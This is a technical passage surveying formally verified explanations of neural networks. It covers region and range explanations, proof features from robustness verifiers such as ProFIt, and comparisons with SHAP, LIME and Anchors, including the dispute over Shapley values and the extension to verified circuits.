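The experiments used three small networks. One predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, with a single hidden layer of 50 units. Another sorts people into seven obesity levels from 15 features, with 40 hidden units in three layers. The third classifies MNIST digits with one hidden layer of 200 units. On the heart-attack network, the averages per explanation were:

| Type of explanation | Features with some freedom | Inequalities or fixed values | Solver calls | Time (s) |
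|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation ("weak") | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Interpolation is fast because it needs only one solver call, while the other methods need at least one per feature. It also gives every feature some freedom. The comparison with ranges is less decisive, because when Labbaf and colleagues checked pairs of explanations, neither the range explanation nor the interpolated one contained the other. They also wrote the range method themselves and strictly limited how many times it could try to widen a feature, so its ranges may be smaller than necessary. Starting the interpolation from the ranges gave strictly larger regions, but describing them took 63.5 inequalities on average.

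The "weak" algorithm returned formulas with about 51 inequalities for the heart-attack network, 46 for obesity and 209 for MNIST. In each case this is almost exactly the number of hidden units plus the number of rival classes, probably because the proof starts from a single input, fixes the sign of every unit there, and then compares the scores. If so, the regions lie mostly within the piece of input space around that input where the network is linear, and the formulas would grow longer with every unit added to the network.

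The "stronger" algorithm did not allow any feature to vary on any of the three networks, so it returned the original input. By contrast, the "weaker" algorithm produced an average of 67,331 inequalities on MNIST.

Thorough reduction made the formulas for the heart-attack network short enough to read. It cut them from 51 inequalities to 3.8 with the "strong" algorithm, which took 17 seconds, and to 6.4 with the "weak" algorithm, which took 8 seconds. On the obesity and MNIST networks, it exceeded the two-hour limit for the whole dataset.

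Labbaf and colleagues also compared SpEXplAIn's running time with VeriX's on MNIST images. As the images grew from 10 by 10 pixels to 50 by 50, VeriX's time rose steeply because it tests one pixel at a time, while SpEXplAIn's changed little. Adding hidden layers slowed SpEXplAIn more than VeriX. SpEXplAIn's solver has no optimisations for neural networks, so adding them could reduce this slowdown.

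### Readability against coverage

The toy network shows what each kind of explanation gains in coverage:

| Explanation of class A | Where it comes from | Share of the region covered |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | fixed value | 0% |
| x1 ≤ 0.168 | range, linear bounds | 58% |
| x1 < 0.6 | range, exact | 80% |
| x1 < 0.8 and x3 < 0.8 | largest box | 81% |
| x1 + x3/2 < 0.1 | region, linear bounds | 55% |
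| 2·x1 + x3 ≤ 0 | region, interpolation and Reduce | 50% |
| the three inequalities with limit 2.6 | region, interpolation | 99% |

For most readers, "x1 is below 0.6" is probably the best explanation here, even though it leaves out a fifth of the region. But a general region can be as easy to read as a range. In an example from Kolárik and colleagues, with features between 0 and 4, the single inequality x1 + x3 ≥ 4 guarantees the class across half of the input space. Their range explanation, with x1 from 1 to 4 and x3 from 3 to 4, covers less than a fifth.

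The trade-off is harsher on real networks. Labbaf and colleagues claim that their explanations are "more meaningful for the user" on every benchmark, but they didn't test this with users. Few people could make sense of 51 inequalities in 13 variables, and the same paper lists formulas that are "too complicated to read" among its practical problems. Its plots of two features at a time help, but some are projections. These mark a pair of values as covered if at least one setting of the other 11 features puts the input in the region, so a region can fill the plot and still leave out much of the input space.

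Capture avoids this by fixing the other features, so its plots show exactly what the network does in one slice. On the heart-attack network, Capture with thorough reduction averaged 9.4 inequalities and took 2.5 seconds. In one slice, the network predicted high risk for older patients with lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues say this matches real-world intuition, but doctors usually associate heart attacks with high blood pressure. The guarantee concerns only the network's behavior, and a doctor would want to know about a relation that looks medically wrong before trusting the network.

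For digit images, Kolárik and colleagues found that the "strong" algorithm produced smaller regions than "weak" but showed the relevant pixels more clearly, so more coverage isn't always the aim.

### Splitting the network into linear pieces

In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini describe everything the network does in a chosen region, without singling out one class. They use an optimiser to list every combination of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur there. For each combination the network is exactly linear, so the method reports the weight of each feature and the inequalities defining where those weights apply.

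The toy network has eight such pieces within radius 1. In the piece where all three units are active, B's score is 2·x1 + x3, so feature 2 has no weight. Where x2 is larger than x1 and all the other signs stay the same, the score is x1 + x2 + x3, so feature 2 has the same weight as the others.

Dethise and Canini's main example is Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video from 25 inputs. They varied two inputs, the network speed and the amount of video already in the buffer, and held the rest at their averages. In this slice, better conditions never led to a lower quality, and the choice jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second without using the 1,200 setting. Testing individual inputs could suggest that Pensieve skips this setting but could not prove it.

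The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The examples took from seconds to a few minutes, but Dethise and Canini rule out image classifiers and language models. They recommend looking at two features at a time because people can't picture regions with more dimensions.

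## Which internal features a robustness proof uses

Every method so far explains a prediction in terms of its inputs. If a verifier can prove that the prediction holds with all the features free, the minimal explanation is the empty set, which shows only that no change within the radius changes the prediction. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, study these cases by looking for the hidden units that the proof depends on most.

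A correct proof can reveal very little about what a network has learned. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a classifier that gives every input the same class is robust but useless. A network that recognises boats by the water around them could also keep its prediction under every small pixel change. Its proof, like any other, would consist of bounds on thousands of units, ending with a lower bound on the margin. In ordinary software, programmers choose what each variable represents, so a fact such as "the index never exceeds the length of the list" helps to explain why a program works. A range of [0.3, 1.7] for unit 412 doesn't help in this way, because nobody chose what unit 412 represents.

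### Extracting a small set of proof features

Banerjee and colleagues examine the second-to-last layer, whose outputs feed directly into the weighted sums for the class scores. For each unit in this layer, the verifier computes an interval containing every output the unit can produce over the perturbation region. They call this interval a proof feature, though it describes a hidden unit rather than an input variable.

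Pruning a proof feature means setting the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the unit no longer affects any score. A set of proof features is sufficient if the same verifier can still prove the prediction after pruning all the others.

The method ranks the units before pruning any. Let wᵢ be the weight of unit i in the lead over a rival class, and [lᵢ, uᵢ] its interval. The unit's priority is

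|wᵢ| · max(|lᵢ|, |uᵢ|).

Pruning a unit can't change the proved lower bound on the lead by more than the unit's priority, whichever other units have already been pruned. One run of the verifier is enough to compute the priorities of all the units.

The extraction algorithm, ProFIt, then does a binary search. It keeps the half of the units with the highest priorities and runs the verifier. If the proof succeeds, ProFIt discards the other half. If not, it permanently keeps the top half and searches the lower half in the same way. The result always consists of the highest-ranked units down to some cut-off. A layer of 1,000 units takes about ten queries, and each is quick because only the last layer has changed. On a network with 10 million parameters, the whole extraction took 0.3 seconds on a graphics processor.

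ProFIt discards units only after the verifier has succeeded without them, so the final set is guaranteed to be sufficient, but not to be the smallest possible. ProFIt can always discard units whose priorities add up to less than the proved lead, which limits the size of the set, but this limit is loose. In the first version of the paper (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023), the limit averaged 218 units for an MNIST network with 1,000 units in this layer, while the algorithm kept an average of 5.57.

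### What pruning does to the guarantee

On the toy network with features 2 and 3 free, linear bounds prove A. The margin is 2.6 − h1 − h2 − h3, and each hidden unit ranges over [0, 1] and has a priority of 1. Pruning all three leaves a margin of 2.6, so the proof succeeds with no proof features.

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this case, which arises whenever the constants in the last layer already favour the predicted class. ProFIt still returns a non-empty set. On the toy network, it would keep one of the three units and present it as the most important part of the proof of A, although that unit can only raise B's score. The priority is an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish units that support the prediction from units that oppose it.

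This case is not rare, because every classifier has a class with the largest constant, and the proof for any image of that class still holds when the whole layer is removed.

Sufficiency also works differently for internal units than for inputs, because keeping an extra unit can break a guarantee, while fixing an extra input feature never does. With all three inputs of the toy network free at radius 1, the prediction flips at x1 = x3 = 1. If h1 and h3 are pruned, B's score is h2, which is at most 2, and the verifier proves A. That proof holds for the pruned network but not for the original. ProFIt avoids false claims by running only on predictions that the verifier has already proved for the full network, so its own guarantee adds nothing about the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) closes this gap for circuits, which are parts of a network, by verifying the circuit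 and the full network together and bounding the distance between their logits over the region.

### How few units are enough

The experiments used the α-CROWN verifier on convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the first 500 test images from each dataset. The table gives the average number of units kept at the smaller of two radii for each dataset (0.02 for MNIST and 0.2/255 for CIFAR-10). Standard networks had no special training for robustness. PGD networks were trained on images altered by an attack, CROWN-IBP networks were trained against a verifier's bounds, and COLT combines the two approaches. The last three columns use the same binary search with different rankings.

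| Network | Images proved | Units in layer | Random ranking | Gradient ranking | ProFIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 459 | 100 | 20.31 | 5.25 | 1.96 |
| MNIST, PGD | 415 | 1,000 | 93.29 | 13.73 | 6.02 |
| MNIST, COLT | 480 | 100 | 14.45 | 5.43 | 3.46 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 482 | 100 | 9.51 | 6.73 | 6.16 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 277 | 100 | 30.36 | 18.28 | 11.12 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 298 | 100 | 31.22 | 16.58 | 9.74 |
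| CIFAR-10, COLT | 267 | 250 | 30.10 | 18.13 | 9.03 |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP | 265 | 256 | 7.96 | 7.49 | 5.30 |

The priority ranking works as intended, giving the smallest sets in every row. For the standard MNIST network, 449 of the 459 proofs needed five units or fewer. For some of the very small sets, the proof may depend more on the constants in the last layer than on the units in the set, and the averages don't show how many sets this affects.

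Size says little about how a network was trained. The standard network needs the fewest units on MNIST and the most on CIFAR-10.

### Drawing a proof feature

To show what a proof feature responds to, Banerjee and colleagues turn it into an image. The ends of the interval, l and u, are formulas in the limits on each pixel, so software can differentiate them. If pixel i may move by εᵢ, its value in the image is

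½ (∂l/∂εᵢ + ∂u/∂εᵢ),

which is the rate at which the middle of the interval moves as the pixel's range widens.

Under this formula, a unit that is linear over the region contributes nothing to the image, because widening a pixel's range lowers l and raises u by equal amounts and leaves their midpoint unchanged. The paper doesn't discuss this. If the toy network's original input had x3 = 2, for example, h3 would range over [2 − ε₃, 2 + ε₃], and its midpoint would stay at 2 for every radius below 2. The image would be blank at feature 3, even though h3 depends only on that feature. The published images aren't blank, so either everything in them comes from unstable ReLUs or the code computes something else.

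The 2023 version used a more conventional method, averaging the ordinary gradient of the unit's output over 100 random inputs from the region. The later version keeps this method for verifiers that software can't differentiate. Its images, like those from the newer method, carry no guarantee. The method works for linear units, but it can miss a pixel that raises the output in one part of the region and lowers it in another, as x2 does to h1 + h2 when x1 is 0.

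### Training methods and spurious pixels

Banerjee and colleagues compare these images for the highest-priority proof feature. They count a pixel as spurious if it belongs to the background and meaningful if it belongs to the object.

For standard networks, the images highlight parts of the object and much of the background. PGD training removes some of the background. CROWN-IBP removes most of it, but also loses some meaningful parts of the object. COLT falls between the two, removing background pixels but keeping more of the object than CROWN-IBP does. For PGD and COLT networks trained on MNIST, the images highlight fewer pixels when the network was trained to withstand larger changes.

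Training against bounds plausibly causes the loss of meaningful pixels because it penalises the worst case over all pixels at once, and every pixel that a network responds to can widen those bounds. Ignoring a weakly informative pixel may reduce the penalty enough to outweigh the lost accuracy. Singh and colleagues say more generally that an imprecise verifier in the training loop can restrict a network too much and significantly reduce its accuracy.

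The result varies between provable training methods. For SABR, a newer one, the image looked sensible on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. Banerjee and colleagues tentatively attribute the MNIST result to too much regularisation. They also softened their abstract, which said in 2023 that proofs for standard networks "rely on spurious input features" and in 2024 that they rely on them more than proofs for robustly trained networks do. The later wording fits the evidence better.

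That evidence is a set of example images that the authors judged by eye. They don't report what share of the gradient falls on the background or how many images show the pattern. A check with MNIST networks of identical architecture gave the same impression, so differences in architecture are unlikely to explain the result.

The definition of "spurious" is also doubtful for digits. An empty patch of background can distinguish a 3 from an 8, so a network that uses it may be relying on a valid feature. This objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where the background is separate from the object.

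It is also unclear how much the proofs contribute to the finding. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which adversarially trained networks already depended more on features people recognise. If the images are averages of ordinary gradients, as they were in 2023, the proof only determines which unit to draw.

### From the proof to the network

Singh and colleagues argue from these results that if a proof rests on features that mean nothing to people, the network's behaviour isn't trustworthy, even though the proof is correct. A provably robust network can certainly be untrustworthy, as the classifier that always gives the same answer shows. But it is harder to infer which features the network uses from those the proof uses, and that inference can fail in both directions.

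A proof doesn't always need every unit that affects the network's output. In the toy network, all three units affect B's score, but the proof of A needs none of them. Linear proofs can also be short for purely mathematical reasons. When a set of linear constraints on d variables has no solution, some subset of at most d + 1 of them is enough to prove it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses this fact to compress proofs. A network with thousands of active units can therefore have a proof that uses only a few constraints.

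A proof can also use a unit that has no effect on the network's output. If we add a unit ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2.5) to the toy network and free features 1 and 2, the sum h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, so the new unit always outputs 0. But linear bounds let the sum reach 3 and give the unit the interval [0, 0.5], so it gets a positive priority whenever it has a nonzero weight in the margin. Proofs from real verifiers also contain a lot of unneeded material. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that remove facts a verifier derived but didn't need, along with other unnecessary dependencies. The best of them made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller.

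Different verifiers may find different proofs, but Banerjee and colleagues show that the top unit is usually the same. They compared α-CROWN with DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes, and found the same top unit in at least 97 per cent of cases on every network. Agreement on the top ten units was lower, falling to 80 per cent on one MNIST network. In an earlier comparison of DeepZ with plain intervals, from 2023, the top unit was always the same on COLT networks for MNIST, and the whole extracted set matched 82 per cent of the time.

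This shows that the ranking is stable, but it is weak evidence about the network. Half of the priority formula is the unit's weight, which is the same for every verifier, so a unit with a large weight will tend to rank high regardless of the bounds in the other half. The comparison also covers only predictions that both verifiers can prove.

The proof shows that no change to the background within the radius can alter the class, so if the network relies on the background in a harmful way, the effect must appear under larger changes, which the proof doesn't cover. Replacing the whole background and checking whether the prediction changes would test this directly, but Banerjee and colleagues report no such test. Their images are a reasonable way to decide which networks to test first.

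### Patterns of active units

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, take a related approach that leaves the network intact. They record which hidden units are active and which output zero, then look for a minimal set of these states such that every input that produces them provably gets the same class.

On the toy network within radius 1, "h3 is off" is one such pattern, because B then scores at most 2. "h1 and h2 are both off" is another, because B then scores at most 1, but turning off only h1 or only h2 is not enough. These statements are true of the original network. Adding a state to a pattern only narrows the set of inputs it covers, so it never makes the pattern less safe. Geng and colleagues can therefore use a version of the deletion algorithm, with states in place of input features.

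In an ACAS Xu network, verified boxes around three reference inputs covered 4.23 per cent of the input region for which the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36 per cent, and removing unnecessary states raised this to 32.43 per cent.

For the image classifier VGG-19, Geng and colleagues estimated the important units from adversarial examples because verifying the patterns was impractical. They describe "potential causal links" between units and robustness and leave the meaning of individual units to future work.

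## Comparison with other interpretability methods

Far more people use gradients, LIME or SHAP than verified explanations, because these methods are quick and run on networks of almost any size. They also provide different information from verified explanations. A fair comparison has to cover what each explanation means, which inputs it applies to, what guarantees that it is correct and how much computation it requires.

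### What each method claims

Gradient saliency scores each feature by how fast the margin, or a class's logit, changes when that feature moves slightly. It needs one backward pass and works best for very small changes to a single input. On the toy network, every feature scores 0 because all three hidden sums are 0 at the original input, where common software sets the slope of ReLU to 0. More generally, saliency doesn't account for units that are off at the input but would switch on nearby.

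Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, then multiply each feature's average by its change from the baseline. The scores add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the input, which is useful when there is a natural baseline. But the choice of baseline can change how the features rank. The toy network assigns both (1, 0.5, 1) and (0.7, 1, 1) to class B. With the first as the baseline, features 1, 2 and 3 contribute 2, 0 and 1 to the margin, and with the second they contribute 0.7, 1 and 1. Feature 2, which is irrelevant at radius 1, moves from last place to joint first.

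LIME, a surrogate method, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs at sampled points. It works best when someone can query the model but not inspect it, and when the model is nearly linear around the input. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which are the features' average contributions to the output. Verified SHAP computes bounds on these values. SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output, so SHAP suits questions such as why a predicted house price is above average.

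Anchors searches for a short rule that gives the same class for a high share of sampled inputs, often 95 per cent. Such a rule is the statistical counterpart of a sufficient explanation and is suitable when rare exceptions are acceptable. On the toy network, with inputs drawn evenly from the region of radius 1, the prediction is A about 99 per cent of the time even when every feature varies. Anchors would therefore return the empty rule, while a proof has to fix feature 1 or feature 3. The remaining 1 per cent may matter more when someone chooses the inputs deliberately than when they are drawn at random.

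Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes internally. One common result is a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour when they replace the activations of everything else. In the best case, a circuit explains how the network handles a whole type of input, which a set of pixels from one image can't do.

| Method | What it claims | Inputs covered | Guarantee | Main cost |
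|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanation | these features are enough for the class | every input in the region | proof | many verifier queries |
| Gradient saliency | the output is most sensitive to these features | one input | exact slope, away from kinks | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | each feature's share of a change from a baseline | points on one line | shares add up to the change | many backward passes |
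| LIME | a weighted sum imitates the model nearby | sampled points | none beyond the sample | many runs of the model |
| SHAP | each feature's average contribution | a distribution of inputs | scores add up, but most are estimates | many runs of the model |
| Anchors | this rule usually gives the class | a distribution of inputs | statistical | many runs of the model |
| Circuit discovery | this part of the network reproduces a behaviour | tested inputs | usually none beyond the tests | many runs of the model |

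The sufficient explanation has the strongest guarantee in the table, but unlike some of the others, it doesn't rank the features or show whether each one raises or lowers the output. Its region may also leave out changes that a user cares about.

### Direct comparisons with LIME and Anchors

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with LIME and Anchors on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs. VeriX's explanations for digits averaged 181 pixels, compared with 433 for LIME and 495 for Anchors. For traffic signs, the averages were 357 pixels for VeriX and 453 for LIME. VeriX took 175 seconds to explain a digit, compared with about 9 for LIME, and 854 seconds to explain a sign, compared with about 8 for LIME.

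Explanation sizes aren't fully comparable across these methods. LIME and Anchors work with segments (patches of neighbouring pixels), so a single important pixel brings its whole patch into the explanation. LIME also gives every segment a weight, so the size of its explanation depends on how many segments someone chooses to keep.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the pixels in an Anchors explanation are enough to determine the prediction. For 100 images from each dataset, they kept those pixels and replaced the rest with parts of other images. An explanation passed if the prediction never changed.

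| Replacements tried per image | Digits: explanations that passed | Traffic signs: explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

In one case, a new background made the network classify a "keep right" sign as a "yield" sign with 99.92 per cent confidence. The falling pass rates illustrate why testing can't establish sufficiency, since an explanation that passes ten tests may still fail in the next ninety.

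The same table in VeriX's evaluation gives VeriX a score of 100 per cent, but for a much easier requirement. VeriX proves that the prediction holds when the free pixels change by at most 0.05 on digits and 0.005 on traffic signs. Replacing the background changes pixels by far more than that, and Wu and colleagues didn't test VeriX's explanations this way. The explanations could easily fail such a test. On the toy network, for example, {1} is sufficient within radius 1, but setting x2 to 3 flips the prediction while x1 stays at 0. Anchors also guarantees only that most inputs keep their class, so a single failure among 1,000 doesn't violate its guarantee. The experiment shows that Anchors has no worst-case guarantee, but not which method gives the more reliable explanation under large changes.

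### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP has drawn the sharpest criticism from researchers who work on sufficient explanations. They argue that a feature can score highly without appearing in any minimal explanation, and that a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself can score zero. This objection applies even to exact Shapley values, so neither better sampling nor the guaranteed bounds of Verified SHAP would resolve it.

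*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it outputs −0.5 if x2 is 0 and 1.5 if x2 is 1. The input to explain is x1 = x2 = 1, where the output is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees this output, so {1} is the only minimal explanation and feature 2 is irrelevant.

SHAP starts from the average output over all inputs that agree with the original on the fixed features:

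| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

With two features, a Shapley value is the average of the change a feature makes when it is fixed first and when it is fixed second. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average output by 0.25, and fixing it second lowers it by 0.25, so feature 1 scores 0. Fixing feature 2 first raises the average output by 0.5, and fixing it second changes nothing, so feature 2 scores 0.25, and SHAP attributes the whole change to the irrelevant feature.

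The later overview *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a second example with a three-feature classifier. Again only feature 1 matters for the prediction, but its score is 0, while features 2 and 3 have scores of 0.083 and −0.5.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Boolean functions with misleading scores exist for any number of features above two or three, so such cases aren't limited to tiny tables. They also occur among smoother functions, which may be closer to real models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability* gives a continuous function of two real-valued features whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, yet the relevant feature still scores 0. Both results show that such functions exist, but they provide little evidence about how often SHAP misleads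 on models that people actually train.

The toy network, which was not designed as a counterexample to SHAP, shows how SHAP scores can differ from formal relevance. Suppose each feature is equally likely to take any value in [−1, 1], and SHAP explains the margin. Feature 3 affects only h3, whose average is 0.25 when x3 varies and 0 when x3 is fixed, so feature 3 scores 0.25. The average of h1 + h2 is 2/3 when features 1 and 2 both vary, 1/2 when one is fixed, and 0 when both are fixed. Fixing feature 2 therefore raises the average margin by 1/6 if it is fixed first and by 1/2 if it is fixed second, so its score is the average, 1/3. Feature 1 likewise scores 1/3. SHAP thus ranks feature 2 joint first, although it is irrelevant at radius 1, and feature 3 last, although fixing it alone guarantees A.

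#### Changing the value function

The critics now blame SHAP's value function rather than Shapley values themselves. A Shapley value divides up whatever quantity a value function assigns to each set of features, and SHAP's value function is the average output. Létoffé and colleagues attribute all the known problems to this choice, and *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes several replacements, two of which matter most here.

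The first replacement uses the probability that the class stays the same when the chosen features are fixed. The second uses 1 if the chosen features are sufficient and 0 if they aren't. On the toy network at radius 1, the different value functions give these scores:

| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin (SHAP) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Probability that the class is A | 0.0052 | 0.0002 | 0.0052 |
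| Whether the fixed features are sufficient | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The probability version ranks feature 2 last but doesn't give it exactly 0, because knowing x2 slightly changes the chance of hitting a counterexample. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that this version can still mislead. They ran a small test on six decision trees from earlier work. Across the trees' 112 possible inputs, the SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified tool never did.

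Létoffé and colleagues prove that the version based on sufficiency gives a score of zero to exactly the irrelevant features. Its scores also don't depend on how people number the classes. SHAP's scores can: if a classifier labels three kinds of flower 0, 1 and 2, renumbering them can change the scores.

Computing the repaired scores can be harder than computing the original SHAP scores. For a family of Boolean circuits where exact SHAP scores take polynomial time, Létoffé and colleagues show that the sufficiency version is NP-hard. Their tool nuSHAP therefore samples the order in which features are fixed. For complicated models, it also checks sufficiency only against a finite list of recorded inputs. This is a much weaker guarantee than a verifier's proof, because an input outside the list could still contradict the claim.

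*Towards Rigorous Explainability* compares the two tools' five highest-ranked features on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, giving most weight to the top three. An agreement of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no overlap. For the original signed SHAP scores, average agreement was 0.84 on iris (a small flower dataset), 0.37 on the Adult income data and 0 on MNIST. The paper concludes that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for iris but describes the larger datasets fairly well. On MNIST, nuSHAP was faster, taking 49 seconds against 281.

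Low agreement shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but not which ranking is better, since two methods can easily pick different pixels from the same stroke.

#### Whether SHAP is wrong

The critics call a feature's score misleading when it disagrees with the feature's relevance, meaning its membership in at least one minimal explanation. By that standard, SHAP gives misleading scores, while the sufficiency version cannot. But SHAP was designed to explain how far an output is from its average, and its score for feature 2 of the toy network is defensible for that purpose, because learning that x2 is 0 raises the average margin when feature 1 is unknown.

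Another weakness of the repaired scores, which SHAP does not share, is that they treat a set that fails on one input in a million the same as a set that fails half the time. They also depend on the radius, whereas SHAP's scores depend on the distribution of inputs. At radius 0.8, nothing can flip the toy network's prediction, so every feature scores 0, but at radius 1.5, feature 2 scores 1/6.

SHAP scores do measure something, as the method's defenders say, but its critics are right that people misread them. Someone who sees a score of zero will usually assume that the feature didn't matter, which doesn't follow. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that the game behind Shapley values doesn't match the purposes for which people use the scores.

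### Whether people understand sufficient explanations

A guarantee is of little use to someone who can't tell what it means for the prediction. FAME's final explanations for one digit network averaged 224 of 784 pixels, scattered over the stroke and the background. Few people could remember such a set, let alone use it to predict how the network would classify another digit. Létoffé and colleagues compared only the top five features in the SHAP experiment because people can grasp only a few.

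The published evaluations of VeriX, FAME and FaVeX measure explanation size and running time but include no user study. De Palma and colleagues describe the confirmed pixels of a digit as interpretable, but this is their own judgement. The closest evidence from users is in the 2018 paper that introduced Anchors, where Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately with Anchors' rules than with linear explanations. Those rules were short and used readable features, so the result is better evidence for sufficient explanations on small tables than on images.

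The background pixels in an explanation are hard to interpret but may be its most informative part. Wu and colleagues explain the classification of a handwritten 2 by noting that the network must use certain dark pixels to rule out a 0 or a 3. A heatmap that highlights only the stroke would not show this. But the reason these pixels matter becomes clear only when the reader sees the counterexample, in which they are bright and the prediction changes.

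VeriX can show this directly, since each pixel in a minimal explanation has its own counterexample that the network assigns to a different class. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues colour the pixels according to whether they help to rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2, which divides the explanation into a few groups without changing its pixels. They also map how the irrelevant pixels spread as the radius shrinks from 100 per cent to 5 per cent of the brightness range. The map for one image of a 0 shows the shape of the digit, and at a radius of 1 per cent every pixel is irrelevant.

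Treating each segment as one feature also makes explanations easier to read. The definition of sufficiency doesn't change, and the deletion algorithm needs only one query per segment, far fewer than one per pixel. However, the algorithm has to fix a whole segment even if only one pixel in it matters. On the toy network, grouping features 1 and 2 leaves two minimal explanations, the group {1, 2} and the single feature {3}. A tool that returns the group includes feature 2 only because it was grouped with feature 1. Poor segments make this worse. In the traffic-sign experiment, strong light behind a sign distorted the segmentation, and Anchors returned a region that extended beyond the sign.

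Explanations using concepts such as "has a closed loop" would be better still, but a verifier needs a precise set of inputs. It can vary a pixel between two numbers, but to use this concept, someone would first have to specify exactly which images have a closed loop. One option is a network that predicts named concepts and then computes the class from them. A verifier could prove which concepts are sufficient for the class, but this proof would not show that the network had detected them correctly.

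### Transformers and language models

The definition of a sufficient explanation could apply to language models. For example, one could ask which words of a prompt guarantee the next token, whatever the other words are. In practice, such guarantees have been proved only for small text classifiers. The experiment described earlier showed that even robustness is hard to certify for a language model as old as GPT-2.

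A perturbation radius suits text poorly because people change a text by replacing words, and a small step from one word's embedding usually doesn't reach another word's. Checking every combination of replacements is exact but quickly becomes impossible, since a 20-word sentence with ten alternatives for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions. A box around the embeddings covers all these versions at once, but a counterexample in the box may not match any text a user could type.

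Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different words, makes bounding harder. It computes a weighted average in which both the weights and the values depend on the input. Suppose two words both have the value 1. Their average is exactly 1 whatever the weights are, because the weights add up to 1. If an interval analysis uses only the fact that each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7, it bounds the result by [0.6, 1.4]. The analysis of the two-line program at the start loses precision in the same way, but here the loss happens at every attention head. Better domains can keep track of how the weights are related, but they still have to approximate products and exponentials, which a pair of straight lines often fits poorly.

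These losses multiply across layers, so if each layer made the bounds 1.5 times wider than necessary, 12 layers would make them about 130 times too wide. Branch and bound can recover some of this precision for ReLU networks because splitting on the sign of a unit's input makes the unit exactly linear in each branch, whereas splitting the range of a product or an exponential only makes it closer to linear.

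A language model's output is also more complicated than a class. A sufficient explanation for one token doesn't cover the text that follows, and a different first token can still begin an answer with the same meaning. To explain why a model refused a request, a verifier would first need a formal definition of refusal. Gradients, SHAP and circuit discovery face some of these problems too, but they can return a result on a large model, where verified methods usually return "undecided".

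### Circuits with guarantees

Circuit discovery scales to language models because it mostly needs ordinary runs of the model. Researchers remove a component, replace its activations with other values (called patching), and check whether the behaviour persists on a set of examples. As with Anchors, a circuit that works on those examples may fail on other inputs.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the examples with a continuous region. A circuit C of a network G is input-robust if

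for every input z in the region, ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where f_C is the output of the circuit with every other component set to a constant, and δ is the permitted difference. To prove this, the method places a copy of the circuit next to the full network, gives both the same input and asks a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. If no logit differs by more than δ and the circuit's margin is always above 2δ, the full network's prediction is also constant.

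The error depends on which constants replace the removed components. Suppose the circuit for the toy network keeps h1 and h2 but removes h3. With all inputs free at radius 1, replacing h3 with 0 changes B's score by up to 1, and replacing it with 0.5 halves that maximum error. Because any single constant is somewhat arbitrary, the paper also defines patching-robust circuits, whose output must stay within δ of the original for every combination of values that the removed components can take together over the region.

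Minimality is harder to define for circuits than for input features because, as with proof features, keeping an extra component can break the guarantee. The paper illustrates this with a Boolean network whose output always equals x2. The network combines six components by exclusive or, which cancels two equal signals. The first three components carry x2, x1 and x1, and the two copies of x1 cancel, so these three reproduce the output. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x1 leaves a correct circuit with a single component.

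A greedy search that starts with all six components and removes one at a time would do even worse, stopping at five because it could remove only the sixth, which is always 0. In general, if such a search is repeated until no single component can be removed, the number of checks grows with the square of the network's size. A binary search needs only a logarithmic number of checks, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one component that can't be removed. Stronger forms of minimality need extra conditions under which adding components never breaks the circuit. The paper also proves a duality between circuits and small sets of components that block them, similar to the one between explanations and counterexamples.

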